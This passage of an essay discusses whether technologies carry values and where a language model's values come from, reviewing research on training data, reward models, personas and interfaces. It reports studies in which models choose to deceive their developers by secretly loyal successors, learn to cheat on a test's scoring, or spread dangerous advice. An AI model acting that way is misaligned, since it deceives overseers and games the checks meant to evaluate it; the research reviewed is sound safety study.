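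Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and letting the system decide only when they all agree. Suppose one park design scores 8 for safety and 5 for invitingness, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, they tie at 6.5, and raising the first design's safety to 8.2 makes it the winner. If one model instead weights safety at 60 per cent and invitingness at 40, and another does the reverse, they disagree both before and after the improvement, as Raz's example requires. The system can then report a hard choice and leave it to people. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would have to decide which weights are permissible. Both models also use the same 8 for safety, so they would not detect a disagreement between the resident and the teenager about what safety is.

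## Can a technical system carry values of its own?

The neutrality thesis is the view that technical things are neither good nor bad and that only people's uses of them have moral value. Someone who holds it could accept everything Mushkani says about flattened categories and still blame only a council, because a lighting score does nothing to a teenager in a park until the council acts on it. The thesis's best-known critics hold that designers can build a value into a thing, so that it serves that value whoever owns it. Hui goes further and thinks a technology grows out of an understanding of the world. If he is right, nobody can replace that understanding with another and keep the technology.

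### Only use has value

Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality thesis, but other people often take it for granted. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer doesn't care whether it is used to build a house or crush a skull. The fullest argument for the thesis comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). In Miller's reconstruction, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it. He thinks they cannot, so talk of its values is either false or trivial. Pitt asks his critics to point to the value in the blueprint of a road bridge. He says they will find numbers for the clearance, the depth of the roadbed and so on, and he sees no principled way to call one of these a value and not the rest.

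The argument seems to carry over to a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers, none of which looks like a value such as respect for the dead. But Heyndels finds a flaw in Pitt's definition of a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs. On that definition a bridge contains no values. A value such as fairness, however, is the thing people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. Heyndels adds that a purely physical description leaves out more than values. People could not tell from a complete list of a pacemaker's metals that it regulates a heartbeat. They can still find out what it is for, and Heyndels thinks they can find out about values in the same way, through the functions of things.

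Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other good reason. One of his examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The last condition is hard to establish, since the manufacturer can say that the bars help elderly people stand up. It would be even harder to establish for a language model, because almost every weight contributes to many different answers.

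Even if Pitt's argument fails, much of the common-sense view survives. Heyndels treats the neutrality thesis as a claim about every possible artefact, so one counterexample refutes it, but a critic can still believe that hammers are neutral. Neutrality is harder to defend for chatbots. A person with a hammer decides where it lands, but a woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home supplies only the question. If the answers regularly favour the father's safety over family duty, that preference did not come from her.

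### Winner's bridges

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gave the debate its most famous example. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, Winner concluded that Moses built the bridges low to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. Winner defines politics as arrangements of power and authority. On his account, the bridges would enforce such an arrangement long after Moses had gone.

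In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traces the story to two interviews in Caro's book, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who remembered measuring a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges points out that American parkways banned buses and lorries anyway, with one apparent exception, and that people could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Engineers also told him that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal.

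Later measurements partly support Winner. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives Campanella's eastbound average for the Southern State as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and reports his view that buses were banned for the sake of scenery and not because of race. Moses's bridges were unusually low, but their height doesn't establish his motive. If he did want to keep buses out, the bridges would have made the ban more permanent, since a later official could repeal a rule much more easily than raise two hundred bridges.

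Heyndels thinks the historical dispute does not affect the philosophical one, because an imaginary racist bridge refutes the neutrality thesis as well as a real one. The logic is correct, but Winner also wanted to explain how power works in real places, and he has better examples of this. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then, unskilled workers running the machines had replaced the skilled men who organised the union, and the union had collapsed. The machines were useful to McCormick only because he was in a dispute with the union, and they would have been a bad purchase in a factory without one.

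Winner's other main example is a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner says the harvester embodies a social order, though he knows of nobody who thinks its inventors planned the result.

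Winner separately considers a stronger claim, that some technologies are political by nature. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government, because unpredictable control would be intolerable. Solar power, as its advocates describe it, is compatible with local democracy but does not require it. For large systems such as railways, Winner leaves open whether the technology itself requires a hierarchy or a ruling group imposes one for its own purposes. The same question applies to large language models. Training one costs so much that few companies can do it, which favours central control. But a company can give up much of its control over a model's later use by publishing the weights, which lets other people run and alter the model, so keeping that control is a business decision.

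### Designing for a value

*Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) gives a stricter definition than Winner's. An artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to promote that value, proper use does promote it, and this happens because of the design. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it does. A bread knife can be used to kill, but it does not embody killing, since nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its makers intended it to.

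The definition distinguishes the values a system embodies from the values its designers intend and from what happens when people use it. A company's statement of principles therefore doesn't prove that its chatbot embodies fairness, nor does a crash prove that a car embodies danger.

The definition leaves out unintended effects. Nobody designed the harvester to ruin small growers, so by that definition it does not embody their ruin, however reliably it causes it. A recommendation system that unintentionally traps its users among like-minded people raises the same problem. Van de Poel answers that designers who learn of a recurring harm acquire a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody a good value. The account assigns responsibility sensibly, but it also means that two identical harvesters could embody different values if only one inventor had wanted to drive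 out small farms.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects that such accounts make embodied values hard to know and leave no room for them to change. He looks instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. On this view, an investigator could learn about the harvester by studying farms, without knowing its inventors' private thoughts.

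Van de Poel has extended the definition to AI systems. For him, an AI system includes ordinary artefacts, people and the rules they follow, and artificial agents and the coded norms that govern them. Because artificial agents can adapt, they may keep serving a value in conditions their designers did not foresee, or they may stop serving it, which he calls disembodying the value. He also says agents that learn their values from their surroundings embody none at first and may pick up bad ones.

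By this standard, a language model embodies only some of the values its answers reflect. If developers train a model to be polite and it is polite as a result, it embodies politeness. The chatbot that recommends burial nine times in ten is different, since its developers may never have thought about funerals. They wanted answers that raters liked, and the narrower range of answers was a by-product. By van de Poel's reasoning, they would become responsible for correcting the preference for burial once they knew about it. Klenk's standard would count that preference as an embodied value from the start if it made burials more likely. His standard seems more useful here because so much of a model's behaviour comes from text that nobody wrote with the model in mind.

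### Can any method carry any value?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts the "simple thesis" that designers can first perfect the method for building values into a system and then choose the values. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Other moral theories fit less easily, such as those that require only that people have enough of a good like respect. Rights are harder still to fit, because a right cannot easily be weighed against the total benefit to everybody else.

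The formula for post-training shows why it is difficult to train a system to respect a right. A patient has a right to have a hospital chatbot keep her diagnosis secret. Before training, the chatbot would reveal the diagnosis one time in ten when a relative asks. Developers then give that answer a reward 3 points lower than a refusal, with a training strength β of 2. The odds of revealing it fall by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, to roughly 1 in 3,600. If raters also like helpful answers, and this offsets 2 of the 3 points, the chance rises to about 1 in 67. No finite penalty brings it to zero. Training has turned the right into one consideration among others, although a right is supposed to prevent that.

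Developers can add a separate filter that blocks certain outputs however much reward they would earn. Gabriel discusses a related method, constrained optimisation, and notes that people must specify the constraints completely in advance and that agents tend to respect them only approximately. For theories that require only a good enough outcome, he mentions "quantilizers", which can make an agent indifferent between outcomes in a good top tier.

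Developers also cannot avoid choosing values by having a machine learn them from human conduct. Gabriel points out that somebody must still decide whose conduct to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. People can also be wrong about morality, so a perfect record of what they do would not settle what a machine ought to do.

He concludes cautiously that the methods used to build artificial agents "may influence" which values people can encode, and that designers should therefore work deliberately towards systems open to many values. One of his reasons is weaker now. In 2020 he could say that most artificial agents were far from grasping the concept of a reason, which Kantian theories require, but language models now discuss reasons fluently. Still, a model can explain well why nobody should trade away a right while its developers use a reward score that does so.

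Gabriel's doubts may seem to conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. He was warning readers not to expect greater intelligence to make a machine good.

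Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that a particular training method can produce all of them, that they are equally likely, or that developers can change a machine's goal once it has one. Reinforcement learning could therefore favour utilitarian machines even if every other kind is possible. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to have a very complicated goal. Gabriel denies that the technical and moral parts of alignment are "orthogonal", meaning independent, but his claim is about engineering and is compatible with Bostrom's.

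Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not support the view that technical systems are neutral either. The machines he describes all have goals, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. His account leaves open whether values are always goals to pursue. Pao Ding's attentiveness to the ox, for example, is a way of working, and it is not obvious that he is maximising anything.

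### A view of the world in the machinery

Kroes and van de Poel describe values that designers put into an artefact and that other designers could replace. If Hui is right that technology is always also cosmotechnics, an artefact also carries something deeper, which its designers share without having chosen it. In *The Thinking Machine* (2026), a critical reply to Hui's latest book published by e-flux, Lee gives technical detail that helps this argument. Before training begins, developers settle a model's architecture, how it divides text into pieces, what counts as error and how that error is reduced. Training changes the weights only within those limits.

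For example, a religious foundation could reward its recommendation system for prayers said instead of goods bought. The system would still treat each believer as a separate user with a measurable response, and prayer as a quantity to increase. Someone who found that offensive would want a different system, whatever the foundation rewarded.

This view's weakness is that a technology may not require what usually accompanies it. A language model does not need individual users, since a village could put its questions to one model in a weekly meeting. People also need not regard something as a quantity because it was built with numbers. Architects use numbers to design temples, and worshippers do not see the temples as quantities. Training does seem to require some measure of success or error, so the argument is strongest there. It is much less convincing about how people might use the finished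 model.

### Where the two ideas of diversity fit

Winner distinguishes the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. Pluralistic alignment is almost entirely about features and fits best with the idea of embodied value. Its researchers treat training as a form of design through which developers make a model narrower or more plural. An Overton-pluralistic model could meet Kroes and van de Poel's conditions if its designers wanted people to encounter other views and the model showed them those views.

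The other definitions fit less closely. With steerable pluralism, the developer builds a general tool and the user supplies the perspective, which is close to the neutrality thesis and to Gabriel's simple thesis. Distributional pluralism, in which the model reproduces what a population thinks, is less neutral than it sounds. Developers choose the population and the questions, and a model that repeats majority views to millions of people may strengthen them.

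Technodiversity fits the view that a technology carries an understanding of the world, which explains why Hui is not satisfied with better answers from the same chatbot. The redesigns he proposes for recommendation systems also fit, and anyone who believes that technologies embody values could support them. But his example of Pao Ding, a butcher with an ordinary knife, is the kind that someone who thinks technology is neutral would choose. It fits only if Hui counts the butcher's practice as part of the technology.

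### Carrying a value and holding one

A sea dike carries the value of safety, but nothing matters to it. To hold a value, a system must at least accept it as a reason and be able to question it. In *Kant Machine*, Hui addresses the question of holding values when he asks whether a machine can be intelligent and whether it can be moral.

Hui uses a story by Jorge Luis Borges about Funes, a man who can forget nothing and so loses the ability to generalise, to argue against the belief that larger datasets automatically produce machines that know more, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of an interview from July 2026. The story is a good warning, but it describes language models poorly. A model usually has far fewer weights than there were pieces of text in its training, so it cannot remember everything and has to generalise. Hui also thinks that machines that correct themselves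 through feedback behave increasingly like living things rather than clockwork. He compares them to a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and walks on, but adds that this does not make them human.

Hui uses Kant's distinction between judgement that applies a known rule and judgement that starts from a particular case and looks for the rule. A nurse who sends visitors home at eight is applying a rule, but when a dying man's estranged son arrives at midnight, she may have to work out which principle the situation calls for. Lee accepts the distinction but thinks Hui ties the second kind, which Kant called reflective judgement, too closely to recursion, in which a process uses its own results as input.

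Lee objects that recursion takes several forms. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, while in conversation a model's output becomes part of its next input. Both processes feed results back into the system, but this does not mean the model decides whether its standard of error is a good one. A chatbot that apologises and changes its answer normally has the same weights afterwards. The company may later train on the conversation, but that is the company's decision. Lee is right about this, though Hui has called the reflection he finds in machines "preliminary" and purely formal, so their views are closer than Lee's criticism suggests.

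Hui and Lee agree even more closely on moral action. For Kant, a moral agent is autonomous, meaning that it gives itself laws on the basis of reason. Hui says this is by definition impossible for a machine, because a machine always follows rules that others have imposed. Lee recalls Kant's example of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat, which moves by itself once wound up but is not free. A machine could apply Kant's test of morality by checking whether everybody could act on a given principle, but the test's authority would still come from outside the machine.

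People also learn their morals from others, but a Kantian will answer that an adult can examine what her parents taught her and reject it. A chatbot can give reasons against an instruction and refuse to follow it, but Kant would not count this as freedom, because he considered a chain of inner causes a mechanism even in a human being. People differ from the turnspit only if there is more to them than that chain. The argument separates people from machines only for those who accept Kant's view of human freedom, and no experiment on a chatbot could settle whether that view is right. Someone who rejects it needs another account of what it is to hold a value, and may find that holding one comes in degrees.

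Hui concludes that how to make AI follow human norms is the wrong question, since norms differ between cultures and within countries, and a machine cannot be morally autonomous. These are good reasons to deny that alignment produces a moral machine. But if a machine always follows other people's rules, it matters a great deal whose rules they are, so alignment is still worth studying. Researchers in pluralistic alignment start from the same disagreement about norms. Lee describes alignment as political, a matter of how people negotiate norms and which institutions answer for AI. He also objects to Hui's comparison of machines with slaves, because it credits AI with an autonomy it lacks. Crediting AI with autonomy lets a company present its own decision about what its chatbot says about funerals as the chatbot's opinion.

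## Which parts of a language model carry its values?

A chatbot that recommends burial nine times in ten reflects the decisions of many people, including those who chose its pretraining text, wrote sample answers and designed its interface. Whether an unintended preference counts as an embodied value depends on the definition, so this section uses a simpler test. A part of the system carries a value if changing that part alone changes what the system tends to favour.

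| Part | Value choice | Who makes it | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Whose writing goes in, and how much of it | The developer's data team | Later training can weaken its influence; removing it means starting again |
| Example answers | What a good answer looks like | Staff, contractors, or another model whose answers they copy | New examples can shift it, often with side effects |
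| Preference ratings | Which of two answers is better | Raters, and the staff who instruct them | New ratings, within limits set by earlier training |
| Written rules | Which principles apply, and which come first | A small group inside the company | The document at once, the trained model only after more training |
| System prompt | The chatbot's role and limits in one product | The developer, or a business that buys access | Anything in it, within minutes |
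| Interface | How many voices the user sees | Product designers | Nearly everything, without any training |
| Institution | What the product is for, and who makes the other choices | Owners and managers, within the law | Ownership, law and purpose, usually slowly |

### Training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the writing about AI in the training text. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in risky situations. In one version's documents the AI systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

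They then gave each version scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The version trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the filtered version 31 per cent. The version trained with stories of bad behaviour chose it 51 per cent of the time, and the version trained with stories of good behaviour 9 per cent. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the test, so the researchers also tested the versions on 1,503 scenarios that had no matching documents. In these, the stories of good behaviour still cut bad choices from 40 per cent to 6, while the stories of bad behaviour made no difference.

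All four versions then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the good stories 9 per cent. Post-training did not erase the difference, perhaps because its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and abusive language, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. The effects of the stories and of post-training also do not simply add up, since the version trained on the bad stories did better than the ordinary one after post-training.

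Adding the good stories only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so a developer can make this change late in a run that takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. But the model was only choosing between two ready-made answers, which is very different from acting, and the value tested, that an AI system should not deceive its makers, is one that nearly everyone shares. The result gives some support to Sorensen and colleagues' idea of representing a population by training on more of its writing, but it doesn't show that 1 per cent more text about sky burial would change a model's advice on funerals.

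### Example answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training on example answers and then on preference ratings. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, took five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

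The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Training one Llama model on the WildChat collection raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability had nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on the Alpaca collection hardly changed its neutrality but made it more supportive by 0.15. The stances in the collections explain most of this difference. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

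Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach a view on immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended towards neutral answers. A developer who trains on it therefore also copies a stance that came from OpenAI's training, even if nobody decided that the new model should be neutral about immigration.

Training a model on examples about one subject can also change its behaviour on others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on dangerous answers to questions about either medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave dangerous advice on other subjects, including cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. A separate language model judged the answers.

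The rate of bad advice on the trained subject predicted the rate on an untrained one, once the researchers had converted both with a function called the probit. This gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies, so that 16 per cent becomes about −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. After the conversion, the rates fell close to a straight line:

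probit(untrained rate) = α + β × probit(trained rate)

With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a rise in dangerous medical advice from 16 to 50 to 84 per cent of answers would correspond to a rise in dangerous home-repair advice from 16 to 31 to 50 per cent. In the main comparison, a straight line fitted every pair of subjects well. Predictions for a model left out of the fitting were less accurate, but in most cases still much better than guessing.

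The usual ways of restraining training, such as a penalty on large weight changes, mostly moved a model along its line, reducing the spread by making the model learn less of everything. A model passes text through a few dozen processing steps, called layers, and restricting training to some of them did more. β was lower in all ten pairs of subjects when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.37 instead of 0.63. The choice of layers made no difference for a second trait, excessive flattery. Flattery learned on legal questions appeared about as often everywhere else, whichever layers the researchers trained.

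How far a behaviour spreads also seems to depend on the character a model is playing when it learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training models in assigned roles, such as a competitor or a playful mentor. A model that learned to cheat on a test's scoring in the competitor's role mostly confined the cheating to that role, by a margin of 34.6 points. The margin fell to 2.0 points in a repeat of the experiment where the role was first trained to respond to ordinary web text as the model's default character would. If this holds generally, developers should take most care with the examples they use to train the ordinary assistant, since whatever it learns is likely to appear elsewhere.

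### Preference ratings

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a model's stances come mostly from the example answers it is trained on before it sees any preference ratings, although critics of post-training usually blame the ratings for narrowing a model's values. When they continued training their models on two popular sets of ratings, using three different methods, the stances learned from the example answers mostly survived. They think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in these sets differ mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers to a question about immigration are favourable and the rater picks the clearer one, the model learns to write more clearly, not to change its stance on immigration.

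They tested the explanation by creating their own ratings for 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. Direct preference optimization now strengthened a stance that the model already had, but moved the model only partway towards the opposite stance. Reinforcement learning left the model's views on immigration almost unchanged, because the method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

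*Value Drifts* describes the effect of ordinary ratings as minimal, which seems an understatement. On climate change, two of the three methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than the Alpaca examples raised it on immigration. A safer conclusion is that examples set a model's stance and ordinary ratings seldom reverse it. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that most of the variety in a model's answers disappeared during training on examples. Neither study reports how much of the stance was already there after pretraining.

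The ratings also reach the model through a reward model, which turns them into scores and has biases of its own. Developers normally build the reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used reward models by, for instance, asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and recording the score of every possible reply. Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

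Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the models favour those things. The same difference appears in the pretrained language models, before any training on ratings. It also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical settings and varied the source and quantity of the ratings.

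The two groups differ less than "Love" and "Freedom" suggest. On average, the top ten replies of the Llama-based models still included more words about relationships (3.7) than about achievement (2.3), while those of the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. One-word answers are also a weak measure of values. Even so, an engineer who picks a base model for its speed or accuracy is also choosing a slight bias in how the system will interpret human preferences, and more ratings may not correct it.

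### Character as a direction

After training, everything the developers taught the model exists only in its weights, and some researchers look for character there. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) takes characters with known scores on the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness, and averages the activations *a* for characters with the same score *s*. It then finds the list of numbers *w* and the constant *b* that best fit s = w·a + b. Adding some of *w*, which is a direction in the space of activations, to the model's activations should push its answers towards the trait.

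Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a larger scale in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. A few dimensions accounted for most of the variation between roles. The largest ran from bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other, and the models' default assistant was very near the consultants. Pushing the activations away from that end changed how the models described themselves. When playing an economist, Qwen normally answers that it is a language model from Alibaba, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

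Some of this character comes from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and significantly less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. So the default character is closer to a consultant than to a priest, and it will answer a mourner's questions about funerals in a consultant's manner, whichever options it lists.

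A direction for character is not a direction for values. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at about the same distance from the assistant, though a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Likewise, a calm, methodical adviser could favour either burial or cremation.

The position also moves during a conversation. In simulated conversations with another model as the user, the assistant stayed in character when discussing coding or writing but drifted in therapy-like exchanges and discussions of its own nature. Emotional disclosure was one trigger, so the grieving woman and a programmer may not be talking to quite the same character. Developers can limit the drift without retraining by keeping the activations within a normal range, but this requires access to the model's internals.

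### Written rules and system prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents, known as model specs or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. These documents affect a model only when developers use them to write examples, grade answers or instruct the model. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* supports publishing them because outsiders can then compare a model's behavior with its stated values, but it criticizes having a small group inside one company write a single set of values for users worldwide. A company could publish separate documents for different cultures, but someone would have to decide who was qualified to write them.

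The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. A funeral director who buys access to a chatbot might use it to tell the chatbot to be gentle and not to discuss prices. The system prompt is the easiest part for an outside organisation to change. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested how far such instructions can make a model's decisions match an organisation's own.

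### Similar accuracy from different policies

Weller and Barkett tested whether a language model weighs the facts of a case as an organisation does, which they call process alignment. They fitted a statistical model to the organisation's past decisions to estimate the weight given to each fact. They did the same for the language model's decisions on the same cases, then compared the two lists of weights using cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 if both lists give the same relative weight to every fact, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposite directions. If a bank gives savings a weight of 2 and years in a job a weight of 1, and a model does the reverse, the cosine is (2×1 + 1×2) / 5 = 0.8.

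In the first study, ten models judged 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between how a model and the court weighed the facts ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with higher similarity also reached the court's verdict more often (a correlation of 0.85). GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to code the facts of the cases. When the prompt described the court's weights, several models that started far from the court moved much closer, one by 0.91.

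The second study used German decisions on consumer credit, with equal numbers of good and bad risks. The five models had similar accuracy, between 44 and 54 per cent, which is close to chance. Their similarity to the bank ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. However, their approval rates differed widely: on 600 cases, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent. Their accuracies of 52.5 and 48.3 per cent imply that DeepSeek approved only about 24 of the 300 good risks. GPT-5.4-mini approved about 199 of them, but also about 209 of the 300 bad risks.

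The accuracy score hides this because it counts a wrongly refused loan and a wrongly granted one as the same error. Even a complete list of decisions may not reveal the reasons behind them. Suppose every foreign worker in a test has an empty bank account and no one else does. A model that rejects foreigners and a model that rejects people without savings will make the same decisions, and telling them apart would take a case such as a foreign worker with savings. Similarly, a recommendation of burial could come from respect for tradition, a tendency to please the family or the habits of the raters. Weller and Barkett's method uses only facts and decisions, so outputs can reveal a policy if the cases vary enough. But the method detects only the effects of facts that someone thought to code, and it assumes that those effects add up.

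Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for fitting weights to its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of credit cases, but the fitted weights showed that the models relied on such protected characteristics less than the bank had.

The bank's own policy gave real weight to sex, marital status and nationality, so it was not one to copy faithfully. When the prompt described that policy, the models relied more on legitimate facts, such as the state of the applicant's current account, but not more on protected characteristics. Claude Haiku 4.5's weight on foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Part of this fall may be arithmetic, because the weights are shares and some must shrink when others grow. Weller and Barkett think earlier safety training may be responsible, but they could not rule out that the models are bad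 at adopting an unfamiliar policy. For steerable pluralism, an inability to follow the bank's policy would be a defect, while a refusal to discriminate would be one of the limits that Sorensen and colleagues allow.

### The interface

A model can keep several views through every stage of training and still present them as one. When modular pluralism merges its community models' comments into one summary, a reader cannot tell which community holds which view, or whether the views conflict. With distributional pluralism, users see even less of the range of views, because each sees only one answer from the distribution.

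*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* traces this to the chat window's origins in help desks and search engines, where one voice gives a finished answer. It proposes showing several named characters at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher, and letting the user choose how many appear and how much they differ. The idea comes partly from online games, where no player sees the whole situation and groups have to pool what they know.

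The argument about flattening is convincing, but the evidence for the remedy is weaker because the review did no user testing of its own. Some of its best evidence comes from chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers. In one study of 94 university students, those who used such a chatbot did better on their research projects. But these chatbots speak with a single voice, so the results support withholding the finished answer more than adding characters.

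A better interface also cannot restore abilities the model has lost. If training has removed a model's ability to recognise the other side of a dilemma, as happened in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, a character assigned to that side will argue it badly. The characters also usually run on the same model and may differ only in tone. The review warns that characters who all share a view could do more harm than a single one, citing an experiment in which a group of like-minded AI agents shifted people's opinions towards their own. Users who choose the characters may pick only opponents they find comfortable, and if the company chooses, it decides which views deserve to be included.

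### The institution behind the other choices

The company that owns a chatbot decides what it is for and who makes the choices in every other part. *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024) divides language technology into five layers, with the software at the centre. The other four are the languages it models, the competing ideas and legal norms around it, the economy that funds it, and the settings in which people use it. The paper offers a design theory, not an experiment, but its history of digital dictionaries shows how long an institution's early choice can last. The standard format grew out of an English word network built at Princeton. European projects attached other languages to it, which left gaps wherever the vocabularies did not match. Researchers in India later built a network with Hindi at its centre, and others then found ways to combine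 the two.

Koch and colleagues add that no public body approves the machine-readable form of a language, as a language board may do for its spelling. Large internet companies mostly decide that form through the data they collect. Companies also make most of the choices in the table without such approval. Someone outside the company can write a system prompt, and can sometimes retrain a model whose weights are public, but has no say over the original training text or ratings. A business that buys a model also gets a way of weighing cases that it did not choose and probably has not measured. Mushkani's procedural pluralism applies here because only the institution can give the people affected a right to change the parts that outsiders do not control.

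### What the experiments compare

These studies show that changing the training text or a set of example answers can shift a model's behaviour on topics well beyond those the change covered, and that the people making the change may not know they are making a choice about values. They provide much weaker evidence of how far such shifts extend in commercial chatbots, because most of the experiments used small models or deliberately one-sided data.

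They also compare language models only with other language models. The closest to a different kind of system is Falcon Mamba, one of the five models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained on dangerous advice. It processes text by a different mechanism from the other four, yet the dangerous advice spread in much the same way. That might mean the mechanism matters little, but all five models learned from large bodies of text and went through post-training to answer an individual's questions, so the comparison doesn't test whether a system's purpose matters. Testing Hui's claim would require a system built for another purpose, such as helping a congregation plan its funerals together, and a way to judge it by what the congregation did as well as by the system's output.

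## Do many separate AI systems amount to technical diversity?

Hui says there is no diversity of artificial intelligences today. Yet in 2025 one public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 language models, as Kim, Garg and colleagues note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Both statements can be true, because two systems can be separate without differing in the way Hui means. Suppose one firm uses a language model to screen job applications. A second firm's system could differ from it to several degrees:

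| The second firm uses | What changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | The owner, and perhaps the instructions | The weights, with every tendency they hold |
| Another fine-tuning (further training) of the same base model | Behaviour on many topics | The pretraining, the architecture and the job |
| A model that another company trained from scratch | The weights, the raters and part of the text | The kind of text, the training method and the job |
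| A model with another architecture | The calculation that turns text into an answer | The kind of text, the measure of success and the job |
| A system built on another idea of what it is for | What counts as doing well | Possibly the chips, the mathematics or even the model |

A town's labour exchange might want a system that finds suitable work for every resident, while a firm might want one that narrows down job applications. A faster way to reject applicants would not help the exchange. Brand names are a poor guide to how much systems differ technically, since a company can fine-tune a rival's model and sell it under its own name.

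### One screener or three

The usual argument for having many systems concerns reliability, not culture. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a whole region planted with a single crop.

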